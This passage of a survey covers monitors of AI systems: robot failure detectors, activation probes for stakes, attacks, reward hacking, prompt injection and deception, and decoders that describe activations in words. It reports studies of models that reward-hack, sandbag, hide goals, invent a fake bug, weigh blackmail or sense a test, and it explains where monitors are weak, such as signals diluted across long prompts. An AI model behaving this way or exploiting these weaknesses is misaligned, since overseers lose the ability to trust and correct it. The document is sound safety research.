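Many of the accuracy figures in this field might be explained by how long each test runs. A test usually ends when the robot succeeds, whereas a failing robot continues until time runs out. A monitor that raises the alarm after a fixed time will therefore catch most failures and flag few successful runs, even with no access to the robot.

Li and colleagues calibrated such a clock the same way as several published monitors. On Sentinel's physical chair-pushing runs, the clock's balanced accuracy was 90%, versions of the plan comparison reached 75% to 85%, and GPT-4o reached 95%. With only 20 runs, these differences mean little. On a simulated pushing task from another set of published tests, the clock scored 97% and the monitor 71%. To isolate the cause, the researchers ran 816 new simulated attempts with a different controller. Changing only the rule for ending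 a run, so that successful runs stopped early, raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%.

An alarm based on elapsed time can be useful to an operator, but it often goes off after a successful robot would have finished, so it doesn't show whether failures can be detected early. To test for early warning, Li and colleagues compared only runs that were still going after a quarter of the maximum time. In that test, the plan comparison scored between 49% and 63% on Sentinel's simulated pushing runs.

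Gu and colleagues controlled for run length. In simulation, they cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest before computing AUROC, and on the physical arm every run of a task lasted equally long. Elapsed time therefore can't explain their results within a task, which makes the modest score of 0.64 on the physical arm more informative than many higher scores.

### Warnings that come too late

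Even an early alarm may come too late for the robot to recover. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) saved the simulator's state at many points in each failed OpenVLA run, then let the robot try again from each one. They defined the *point of no return* as the first of these points after which the estimated chance of success never exceeded 10%.

With a low threshold, the decoder raised an alarm before the point of no return in 88% of failures, with a median of 190 time steps to spare, but it also raised one in 64% of successful runs. A high threshold cut false alarms to 14%, but only 33% of failures triggered an alarm in time, and the median margin fell to 70 steps. Before the point of no return, the decoder's AUROC was 0.71. It read activations, averaged over the image patches, from the network's first layer, where the network has done little of its own processing.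 Much of the decoder's success may therefore come from recognising scenes that tend to lead to failure.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues showed that whether an alarm is too late also depends on what the robot can do in response. They searched 66 simulated failures for moments when the robot still had at least an even chance of success. They found such a moment in 14 of the failures if the robot carried on as before, and in 33 if it first ran a fixed script in which it paused, sometimes put down what it was holding, backed away and then resumed. The same script made recovery less likely with some of the other controllers they tested.

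Both studies were run only in simulation because a physical robot can't be reset to the exact state it was in before it dropped something. On real hardware, people have to estimate the point of no return by watching recordings, as Gu and colleagues did, or by repeating similar situations many times.

### What the robot is about to do

An operator can't tell from a failure score whether the arm is about to drop the lid, press it into the stove, or stop moving. A low score doesn't prove that the robot is safe either, because a robot that skilfully carries out a harmful instruction is succeeding at its task. A decoded intention would be a forecast such as "the gripper will close next", whether or not closing it is a good idea.

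Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor that supplies both. They start with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation as the sum of a few patterns, called *features*, from a large learned collection. Before looking at any features, they wrote a list of concepts. Some describe the present, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe upcoming decisions, such as "gripper closing next". They name a feature after a concept only if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active, and only if this also holds on new runs.

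If the gripper closes just short of a bowl, someone watching can't tell whether the controller misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the monitor reports an early decision to close. The monitor's alarm score is a weighted sum, so software can calculate each named feature's exact contribution. On π0.5, the named features detected failures as well as the full activations did, with an AUROC of 0.991 compared with 0.988 and half as many false alarms. Ahmed and colleagues also ran the monitor on a physical robot.

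To check whether the features influence the robot, the researchers held one feature at a high value throughout simulated runs of OpenVLA. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, the arm moved in the named way in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. Random features of equal strength had no such effect.

Researchers still disagree about how widely such features apply. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier study by Swann and colleagues found that most features were memorised, meaning that they respond only to a narrow set of runs or scenes. At most one in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to the earlier study's method, which averaged all the activations for each camera frame before looking for features. If Swann and colleagues are right about most features, a readout could become meaningless in a new setting, such as a different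 kitchen.

Probes are a simpler method. In the study of 33 OpenVLA layers, probes were trained for 224 statements about objects, such as whether one is on top of another, and 12 about the robot's actions. The action statements cover which object the robot has grasped and which one it should move towards next. A statement about the next object is close to a predicted intention, although its label marks where the arm should go rather than where it went. *Progress Probes* (2026) uses linear probes on π0.5 as a lightweight monitor during a run.

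Finding the right signal is harder in a robot controller than in a language model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that a language model's final step, which turns activations into words, already links directions in the activations to particular outputs. Vision-language-action models have no built-in link for physical quantities, so researchers have to find it from data.

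An operator can read a robot's target correctly and still mispredict its movement. For example, a display might correctly show "target: lid" when the arm will not reach the lid. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could decode the link between the instruction and the scene with over 99% success even though the model's behaviour was faulty. The study traces the fault to a later part of the network, which produces movements. This resembles the chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output did not.

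Steering experiments, which edit activations while the robot runs, test more directly whether a signal affects the robot's behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of OpenVLA in simulation and of π0 on a physical UR5 arm, without retraining. But an edit that changes a robot's movement doesn't necessarily correct it. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a fixed edit made the arm move higher, as intended, but did not achieve a high success rate at the task. The study proposes adjusting the edit continuously in response to what the robot does.

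### Plans that need no decoding

Some robots already store their plans in a form that software can display to people. *ARviz* (2021) describes software for augmented-reality headsets that draws an arrow from a mobile robot to the point it is heading for, even when the robot is behind a wall. The robot's own software supplies the point and updates it as the robot moves. Other displays show a path, a series of navigation points, or a preview of an arm's movement. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) reports an earlier comparison in which navigation points worked best.

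Researchers often say these displays communicate the robot's "intent", but *ReachVox* (2025) notes that the literature doesn't clearly define the term. An arrow to a goal point shows coordinates the robot is using to navigate, whereas a decoder infers something that isn't explicitly stored anywhere in the system. The decoder can therefore be wrong even when the robot does exactly what its controller computed.

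A vision-language-action model also exposes a plan, because each chunk is a list of upcoming movements. A headset could draw the next 8 or 10 steps without a decoder. The drawing would show the gripper moving towards the lid, but not whether the lid will go on the pot or in the bin. Decoding the model's intention could in principle predict further ahead, but with more errors.

Some designs make a longer plan visible. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes systems in which one network generates an image or video of the goal and another computes the movements to reach it. An operator could look at the image or video and reject it before the arm moves. It shows only the goal, though, and the second network may fail to reach it.

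Self-driving systems can expose even more. The planner in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route to propose several paths. It then scores each path and chooses the one with the best score. A display could show the chosen path and the runners-up, which would address the problem of hidden alternatives that arose with chess.

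Decoding could still help explain why the planner chose a path. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) used probes to study driving models' internal predictions, then edited those predictions to make them more accurate. The plans decoded afterwards moved towards safer paths. This evidence comes from more than 400,000 recorded nine-second driving scenes, not from a car on the road.

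## Probes on language-model traffic

A company that serves a language model may have to monitor millions of conversations a day, far more than people could read. Probes suit this work because they reuse activations that the model already computes. The model computes an activation at every layer for each *token*, a small piece of text, and a monitor has to combine all of these activations into a single verdict.

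### From many tokens to one verdict

A *linear probe* gives token i the score

sᵢ = w · xᵢ + b

where xᵢ is the token's activation, w is the list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The dot stands for the weighted sum worked out in the first section. The same function as there converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, and any score above 0 becomes a number above 0.5.

Combining the scores of many tokens is called *pooling*. A monitor can use the mean, the maximum, or only the last token's score. An *attention probe* takes a weighted average of the scores and learns a second list of weights, q, to determine how much each token counts. Token i's share is e^(q · xᵢ) divided by the sum of that quantity over all tokens. A monitor can also compute a moving average, such as mᵢ = 0.5sᵢ + 0.5mᵢ₋₁ with m₀ = 0, and use the highest value it reaches.

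Suppose the hospital agent from the first section is considering the command that deletes both copies of each record and writes "the check passes either way". A probe scores the five tokens −2, −1, −1, 4 and −2, and the alarm goes off above 0.5.

| Pooling | Calculation | Combined score | Converted | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−2 − 1 − 1 + 4 − 2) / 5 | −0.4 | 0.40 | No |
| Last token | −2 | −2.0 | 0.12 | No |
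| Maximum | 4 | 4.0 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Attention, 60% on "either" and 10% on each other token | 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) | 1.8 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Attention, 60% on "way" and 10% on each other token | 0.6 × (−2) + 0.1 × 0 | −1.2 | 0.23 | No |
| Moving average | highest of −1, −1, −1, 1.5, −0.25 | 1.5 | 0.82 | Yes |

The maximum does badly on long texts, although it looks best here. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring too high, the maximum raises a false alarm on about 10% of harmless texts of 1,000 tokens and on practically all of those with 100,000. The mean can miss a brief signal, because a single score of 4 among a thousand scores of −1 hardly changes it.

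### Judging what is at stake

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which the model's words or actions could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. The probes classify the situation, so a high score doesn't mean that the model is about to do something wrong.

GPT-4o wrote the training examples. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words, which a probe could have learned instead of the concept. So they had it invent situations first, then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They discarded ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

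The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers tested them on six datasets from other sources, including chats with an assistant, medical records, conversations between doctors and patients, and requests involving software tools. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as separate language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. GPT-4o labelled the test sets too, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's labelling criteria, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels.

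Probes that used mean or attention pooling did well, while probes that used only the last token did consistently badly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

The reported saving in computation is a factor of about a million. Each activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries, and an attention probe multiplies each entry twice, so it needs roughly 16,000 multiplications per token. A separate monitor with 12 billion parameters needs about 12 billion. This comparison excludes the computation that produces the activations, which is fair only if the operator is already running the model. Someone who had to run Llama again just to obtain the activations would lose the saving.

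Some of the probe's mistakes show how it relied on particular words. It rated a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". In a message that mentioned a jammer, the probe scored that word highly but gave more attention to "research" and "purposes", and rated the message low-stakes. The attention row of the table that puts 60% on "way" shows the same problem. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its accuracy.

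McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade. It sends a language model the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, where the probe is least certain, and averages the model's score with the probe's. With one 8-billion-parameter model, sending 40% of conversations worked about as well as sending all of them. The cascade performed almost as well as the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, with a fraction of the compute.

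Choosing cases near the median makes sense for these test sets because half the examples in each were high-stakes. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary harmless messages, and the cascade would need a different rule.

### Why short training texts weren't enough

A request for help with a cyberattack may take up one line of an enormous prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind faced this problem when building probes to detect such requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, because the activations for their long prompts did not all fit in the training chips' memory. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding a request with computer code.

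| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
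| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean failed because it dilutes a harmful token's score when there are many harmless tokens. Attention pooling can do the same, because its weights must add up to 1. Suppose a harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of each harmless one. Among 1,000 harmless tokens it gets half of the total weight, but among 900,000 it gets about 0.1%.

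Kramár and colleagues tried two new designs. The first, *MultiMax*, has several sets of weights, called heads. Each head keeps only its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up these scores, so extra text can't dilute a high score. But every extra token is another chance for a false alarm, and a MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The second design, which they chose for further tests, slides a ten-token window along the text, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest average. Harmless text outside the window can't dilute a harmful phrase, and a single stray token usually matters less than it would under a plain maximum.

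Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. No design did best on every test. The rolling-window probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of a conversation, about twice as many as Flash did.

The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags prompts that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone, on a measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade with Flash can outperform Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. They warn that the differences in error are uncertain, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Google used these findings when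 it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

### From users' requests to the model's behaviour

The Gemini probes classify user input and don't predict what the model will do with it. Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether a probe could flag an answer while the model was still writing it.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) came closer to doing so in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They took three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, and made two versions of each by training add-on weights. One version was trained on ordinary instructions and answers, and the other on examples of reward hacking. The monitor uses sparse autoencoders, which broke robot activations into named features in the previous section, and a linear classifier for each of the last four layers. The classifiers give each token a probability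 of reward hacking, and the monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens and then over the layers.

The researchers also tested the monitor on versions of the models it had never seen, whose training data contained between 5% and 90% reward-hacking examples. Its F1 scores, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, which is encouraging. But the monitor's training labels recorded which version of the model was running, not whether a particular answer cheated. The two versions used to train the monitor had also learned from different collections of text, so it may have picked up differences in style. A monitor that only recognised the version would do well whenever that version cheated in most of its answers.

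In Llama, the signal was high early in the written reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that averages scores over all the reasoning can miss either pattern. If Qwen's tokens scored 0.2 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning and 0.9 for the rest, the final average would be 0.375, below the monitor's threshold of 0.5. With the same scores in reverse order, an average updated at every token would raise the alarm almost immediately, but one taken at the end would still miss the signal. Wilhelm and colleagues make one decision per answer, so an operator who wanted to interrupt the model would need another rule for pooling scores, and probably a separate one for each model.

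### What an injection probe has learned

An agent can also go wrong by following instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, a web page or a file, instead of its user's request. This is called an *indirect prompt injection*. For example, a form uploaded to the hospital's system could contain a line telling the agent to send patient records to an outside address. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) says that Anthropic runs probes for such attacks across many of its products.

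In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested a probe of this kind on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can operate websites from screenshots. They replayed recorded web tasks and placed a banner with malicious instructions on one screenshot in each task. The probe separated steps with the banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

They then changed only what the banner said and found that the probe had mostly learned to detect a banner with writing on it. The probe separated gibberish banners from clean steps as easily as it separated malicious ones. When the researchers compared malicious banners directly with gibberish ones, the AUROC was 0.489, about the same as guessing. It was 0.990 when they compared malicious banners with a coloured rectangle without text.

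The probe may also have learned something about meaning, since it tended to score malicious banners above harmless instructions (AUROC 0.718). But the comparison used only five harmless instructions and 20 test runs, too few to settle the question.

The probe scored only 0.705 or 0.771 on attacks hidden in text, depending on where the text was. A classifier that used four numbers and no activations scored 1.000. One of those numbers was the prompt's extra length compared with the clean version of the same step, which is always zero for a clean step. A live monitor has no clean version to compare with, so this classifier would be useless in practice. Its perfect score shows that the test can't establish whether a probe responds to the content of an attack.

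Kale and Vishwanath found a similar problem in six text-based agents without using that comparison. Seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of its texts gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. The usual test compares moments just after the agent reads an injection with other moments in attacked runs, which differ in many ways. For a fairer test, they paired each attack with its *clean twin*, the same moment of the same task without the injection, and with a *look-alike*, a harmless notice in the attacker's formatting. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

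Adding such cases to the training data, with the same type of classifier, cut false alarms from 59% to 17% on clean twins and from 95% to 11% on look-alikes. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary material, the retrained probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agents. These figures are for applications that the probe had seen in training. In new applications it caught 82%, hardly better than the standard probe.

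A filter that read only the text also improved with the new training data, and it distinguished attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe did. The probe's threshold carried over much better to new applications, where the probe caught 82% of successful attacks and the filter caught 38%. When the researchers reset both thresholds using ordinary traffic from the new application, the filter caught 87% and the probe caught 74%. The case for reading activations here therefore depends partly on whether an operator can recalibrate the threshold.

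An injection probe's labels mark whether the agent has read an injection, so even a perfect probe would not predict the agent's behaviour. In Kale and Vishwanath's main set of attacks, the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9% to 30% of runs.

### Who counts as a liar

To train a probe for deception, someone has to decide which examples count as deception. That depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to make someone else believe, whereas a judge can often identify reward hacking by inspecting the answer.

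In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) labeled the probe's training examples by the instruction the model had received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model receives either "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "a deceptive person" instead. The researchers then insert the same factual statement as its answer to both, and the probe learns to tell which instruction came before it. The probe doesn't see the last five tokens of the statement, so it can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

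Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported an AUROC above 0.96 in tests that included a model hiding insider trading and a model underperforming on purpose. They also reported detecting at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but Cooney, Africa and Irving found an error in how the released code set the threshold (*Did you lie?*, 2026). Correcting the error lowered detection to 73.2%.

Natarajan and colleagues tried the same pair of instructions on another model, Gemma 2 9B. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to score honest answers above lies. They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance. An instruction about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on MASK to 0.697, though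 the researchers picked it after seeing the results. They conclude that operators should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

A more basic objection is that these experiments label examples by whether the instruction was deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds that probes using this label don't consistently rank actual lies above honest answers.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why better labels are hard to get in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Chughtai helped develop the original probe. In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot that trades on a tip against company policy, then denies to its boss that it had inside information. This denial is hard to label because the model may be trying to mislead someone or playing its assigned character for a user who knows the story is invented.

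Their example from MASK is less clearly deception. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a secret service agent guarding a facility that may have had a security breach, assured the president that everything was secure and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A probe trained on such answers may learn to detect fiction rather than deception. In earlier tests, the instruction-based probes had flagged harmless stories and role-play.

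A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept saying so under questioning. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false answer was not a lie.

Using the chain of thought to label deception avoids some of this ambiguity, because a written plan to mislead is strong evidence of deception. But the method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down. A probe trained on these labels might recognise only text about deceiving people, which a monitor can read without activations.

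Cooney and colleagues, at AISI, accept that a probe used as one tool among several doesn't need to identify intent if it catches harmful behaviour. They set a higher bar for a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal", on which a safety case might rest. Testing a probe for that purpose requires finding out what the model believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection.

### Looking for known falsehoods instead

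Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid this circularity by training 13 models to keep a secret in their answers while reasoning about it openly. One model, which believed its user was a woman, used feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning confirmed the belief, so the denial could count as a lie.

Detectors that didn't read the models' reasoning had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85 on ordinary models told to lie. This fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the specially trained models, where guessing would score 0.50. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

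Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results with more data and larger probes. They looked for statements that the model believes are false, regardless of intent. In most of their training examples, the conversation itself shows whether the model believes what it says, for instance when it contradicts a tool result it has just received. This let them build a collection of 163,016 labelled conversations that they could reuse with different models.

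The agents used to test the probes had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well. An agent can carry out a harmful action without stating anything false, so the monitor supplies a statement for the probe to score. After each tool call, it adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and inserts the answers "No" and "Yes" in turn. The difference between the probe's scores for the two answers shows whether "No" looks like a lie.

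With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best monitors that read the agent's actions, but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. This is strong evidence that probes can compete with language-model monitors on long agent runs, but weaker evidence about intent, because the agents were following instructions to misbehave. The positive cases also begin when the agent starts on its secret task, so the probe detects misbehaviour already under way.

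The researchers also tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. AUROC can't be compared directly with the balanced accuracy above, which depends on a threshold. Comparing the probabilities each model gave to "Yes" and "No" worked about as well as the probe, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908.

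The probe did worst, at 0.63, on a model trained to do badly at maths. The score rose to 0.93 after the model saw an example of its own behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal of doing badly until it saw that example. They may be right, but this is the labelling problem again, because when a probe fails to detect a supposed lie, either the probe or the label may be wrong.

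Another model steered business customers towards a particular cloud company but behaved normally with users of a free version. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model "believes" it has no hidden goal when talking to free users. An inspection before release could therefore miss a goal that becomes active only in certain conversations, which is a reason to monitor the model while it is in use.

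A probe with a high AUROC can miss many deceptive runs when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. Gemini produced the runs, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the recorded text. Such a probe can help review a transcript, but it has no access to anything Gemini computed without writing it down.

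Probes that look for known falsehoods also miss agents that do harm while believing what they say. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes had a 96% to 100% detection rate on a model that knew it was deceiving people, but missed one that believed its harmful behaviour was honest. If the hospital's agent believes that removing duplicates means deleting both copies, it can sincerely answer that it did what the user asked.

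## Decoders that describe activations in words

Engineers have to choose what a probe will detect before they train it. A probe for deception won't reveal that the hospital's agent has misunderstood "remove duplicates", because nobody labelled examples of that mistake. A *text decoder*, which describes an activation in words, can describe something that nobody thought to look for.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a text decoder over these conversations, the foreign language kept appearing in its descriptions long before the model used it. In one conversation, the descriptions included "Russian" before the user had mentioned vodka, the most obvious hint in the message. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the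 answers were still in the original language. A probe for "the user is really Russian" might have picked up the same signal, but nobody had a reason to build one.

### From numbers to text and back

The decoder in this case was a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a method that Anthropic published in May 2026. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training repeats these steps:

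1. The model under study reads some text, and software records one token's activation at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted where a word would normally go. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads the description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original activation.
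4. Software computes the rebuilding error, which is the squared distance between the two lists.
5. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error. It also makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average rebuilding error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

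If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share of that error removed is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached shares of 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking" at a given point in a text.

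Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers to check whether rebuilding activations better brings better descriptions. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 decoder improved from 83% to 86% on one classification test. The researchers note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that anyone needs an NLA.

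A more demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in the models that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to find the root cause of this behaviour. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing the training data. Earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, had not reliably made this possible.

More training doesn't always produce a more useful decoder. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. All test scores rose sharply over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became worse at naming the technique the model had used on a maths problem, even though the activations were rebuilt more and more accurately. Training can push information that matters to an auditor out of the description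 if that information contributes little to rebuilding the activation.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, Opus had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the tool's answer. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, and a separate method that traces the effects of individual features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so a live monitor looking for deception would have had no earlier warning. The researchers concluded from this timing that Opus had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

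In the audit, the researchers also looked for signs that Opus suspected a test without saying so. They decoded 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Opus never mentioned a test in its output. Of 50 recorded coding sessions with real users inside Anthropic, 2 (4%) were counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

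Counting a transcript as showing test awareness if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test makes the measure sensitive to rare mistakes. If each description had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count because of mistakes alone. But the measure changed in the expected direction when the researchers altered the conditions. It fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic, rose when they edited the activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they edited them in the opposite direction.

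*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these experiments show that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. This is a weaker claim than that a sentence such as "this is a safety evaluation context" accurately describes what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the percentages as probabilities. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less evaluation awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens covered little of a long response.

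### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* gives a ranked list of words instead of a description. These are the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either now or later. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

If someone changes one number in an activation slightly, the numbers in the network's final layer change too. The *Jacobian* is the table of these changes per unit of the original change. It depends on the text, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts, counting effects on the current token and all later ones. The result is one fixed table, J, for each layer. To read an activation h, software computes

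word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the table the network itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for every token it can write. The function "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%.

Suppose the hospital agent's activation is (1, 2) and the rows of J are (2, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying J by the activation gives (2, 3). If W has the rows (0, 1) for "both", (1, 0) for "merge" and (1, −1) for "check", and we leave out the rescaling, their scores are 3, 2 and −1. Softmax converts these to about 72%, 27% and 1%, so the readout would be "both, merge, check".

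The readings are single words or parts of words because W has one row per token. An idea such as "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. The list also doesn't show how the words relate, so "both" could mean deleting both records or keeping both. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses part of this problem by scoring longer phrases against an activation, but someone or something still has to propose the phrases.

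The lens also captures only a small part of each activation. Only about 25 of its words are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network and mainly show the next word in the last few layers.

The share of variance is a poor guide to importance, though. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 similar questions.

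Other computations don't depend on what the lens reads. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Sonnet named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might likewise bypass the part of the activations that the lens reads.

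In audits, the lens has revealed concerns and strategies that the model hadn't written down. When an early version of Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, the lens showed "panic" as it changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before its text mentioned anything deceptive. In a blackmail test, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat" while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails that gave it the opportunity. Sonnet didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so an alarm on those words would have detected that it had noticed the opportunity, but would have been wrong as a forecast of blackmail.

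The same test showed that suspecting a scenario is artificial can restrain a model. Patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" indicated that Sonnet had recognised the scenario as artificial. After the researchers removed these patterns, Sonnet attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

In the swapping experiments, the pattern for "ant" might already contain some of the pattern for "6", in which case the swap would change the answer directly, without affecting any reasoning about animals. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers as well. Swaps of the intermediate idea took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to work out the answer.

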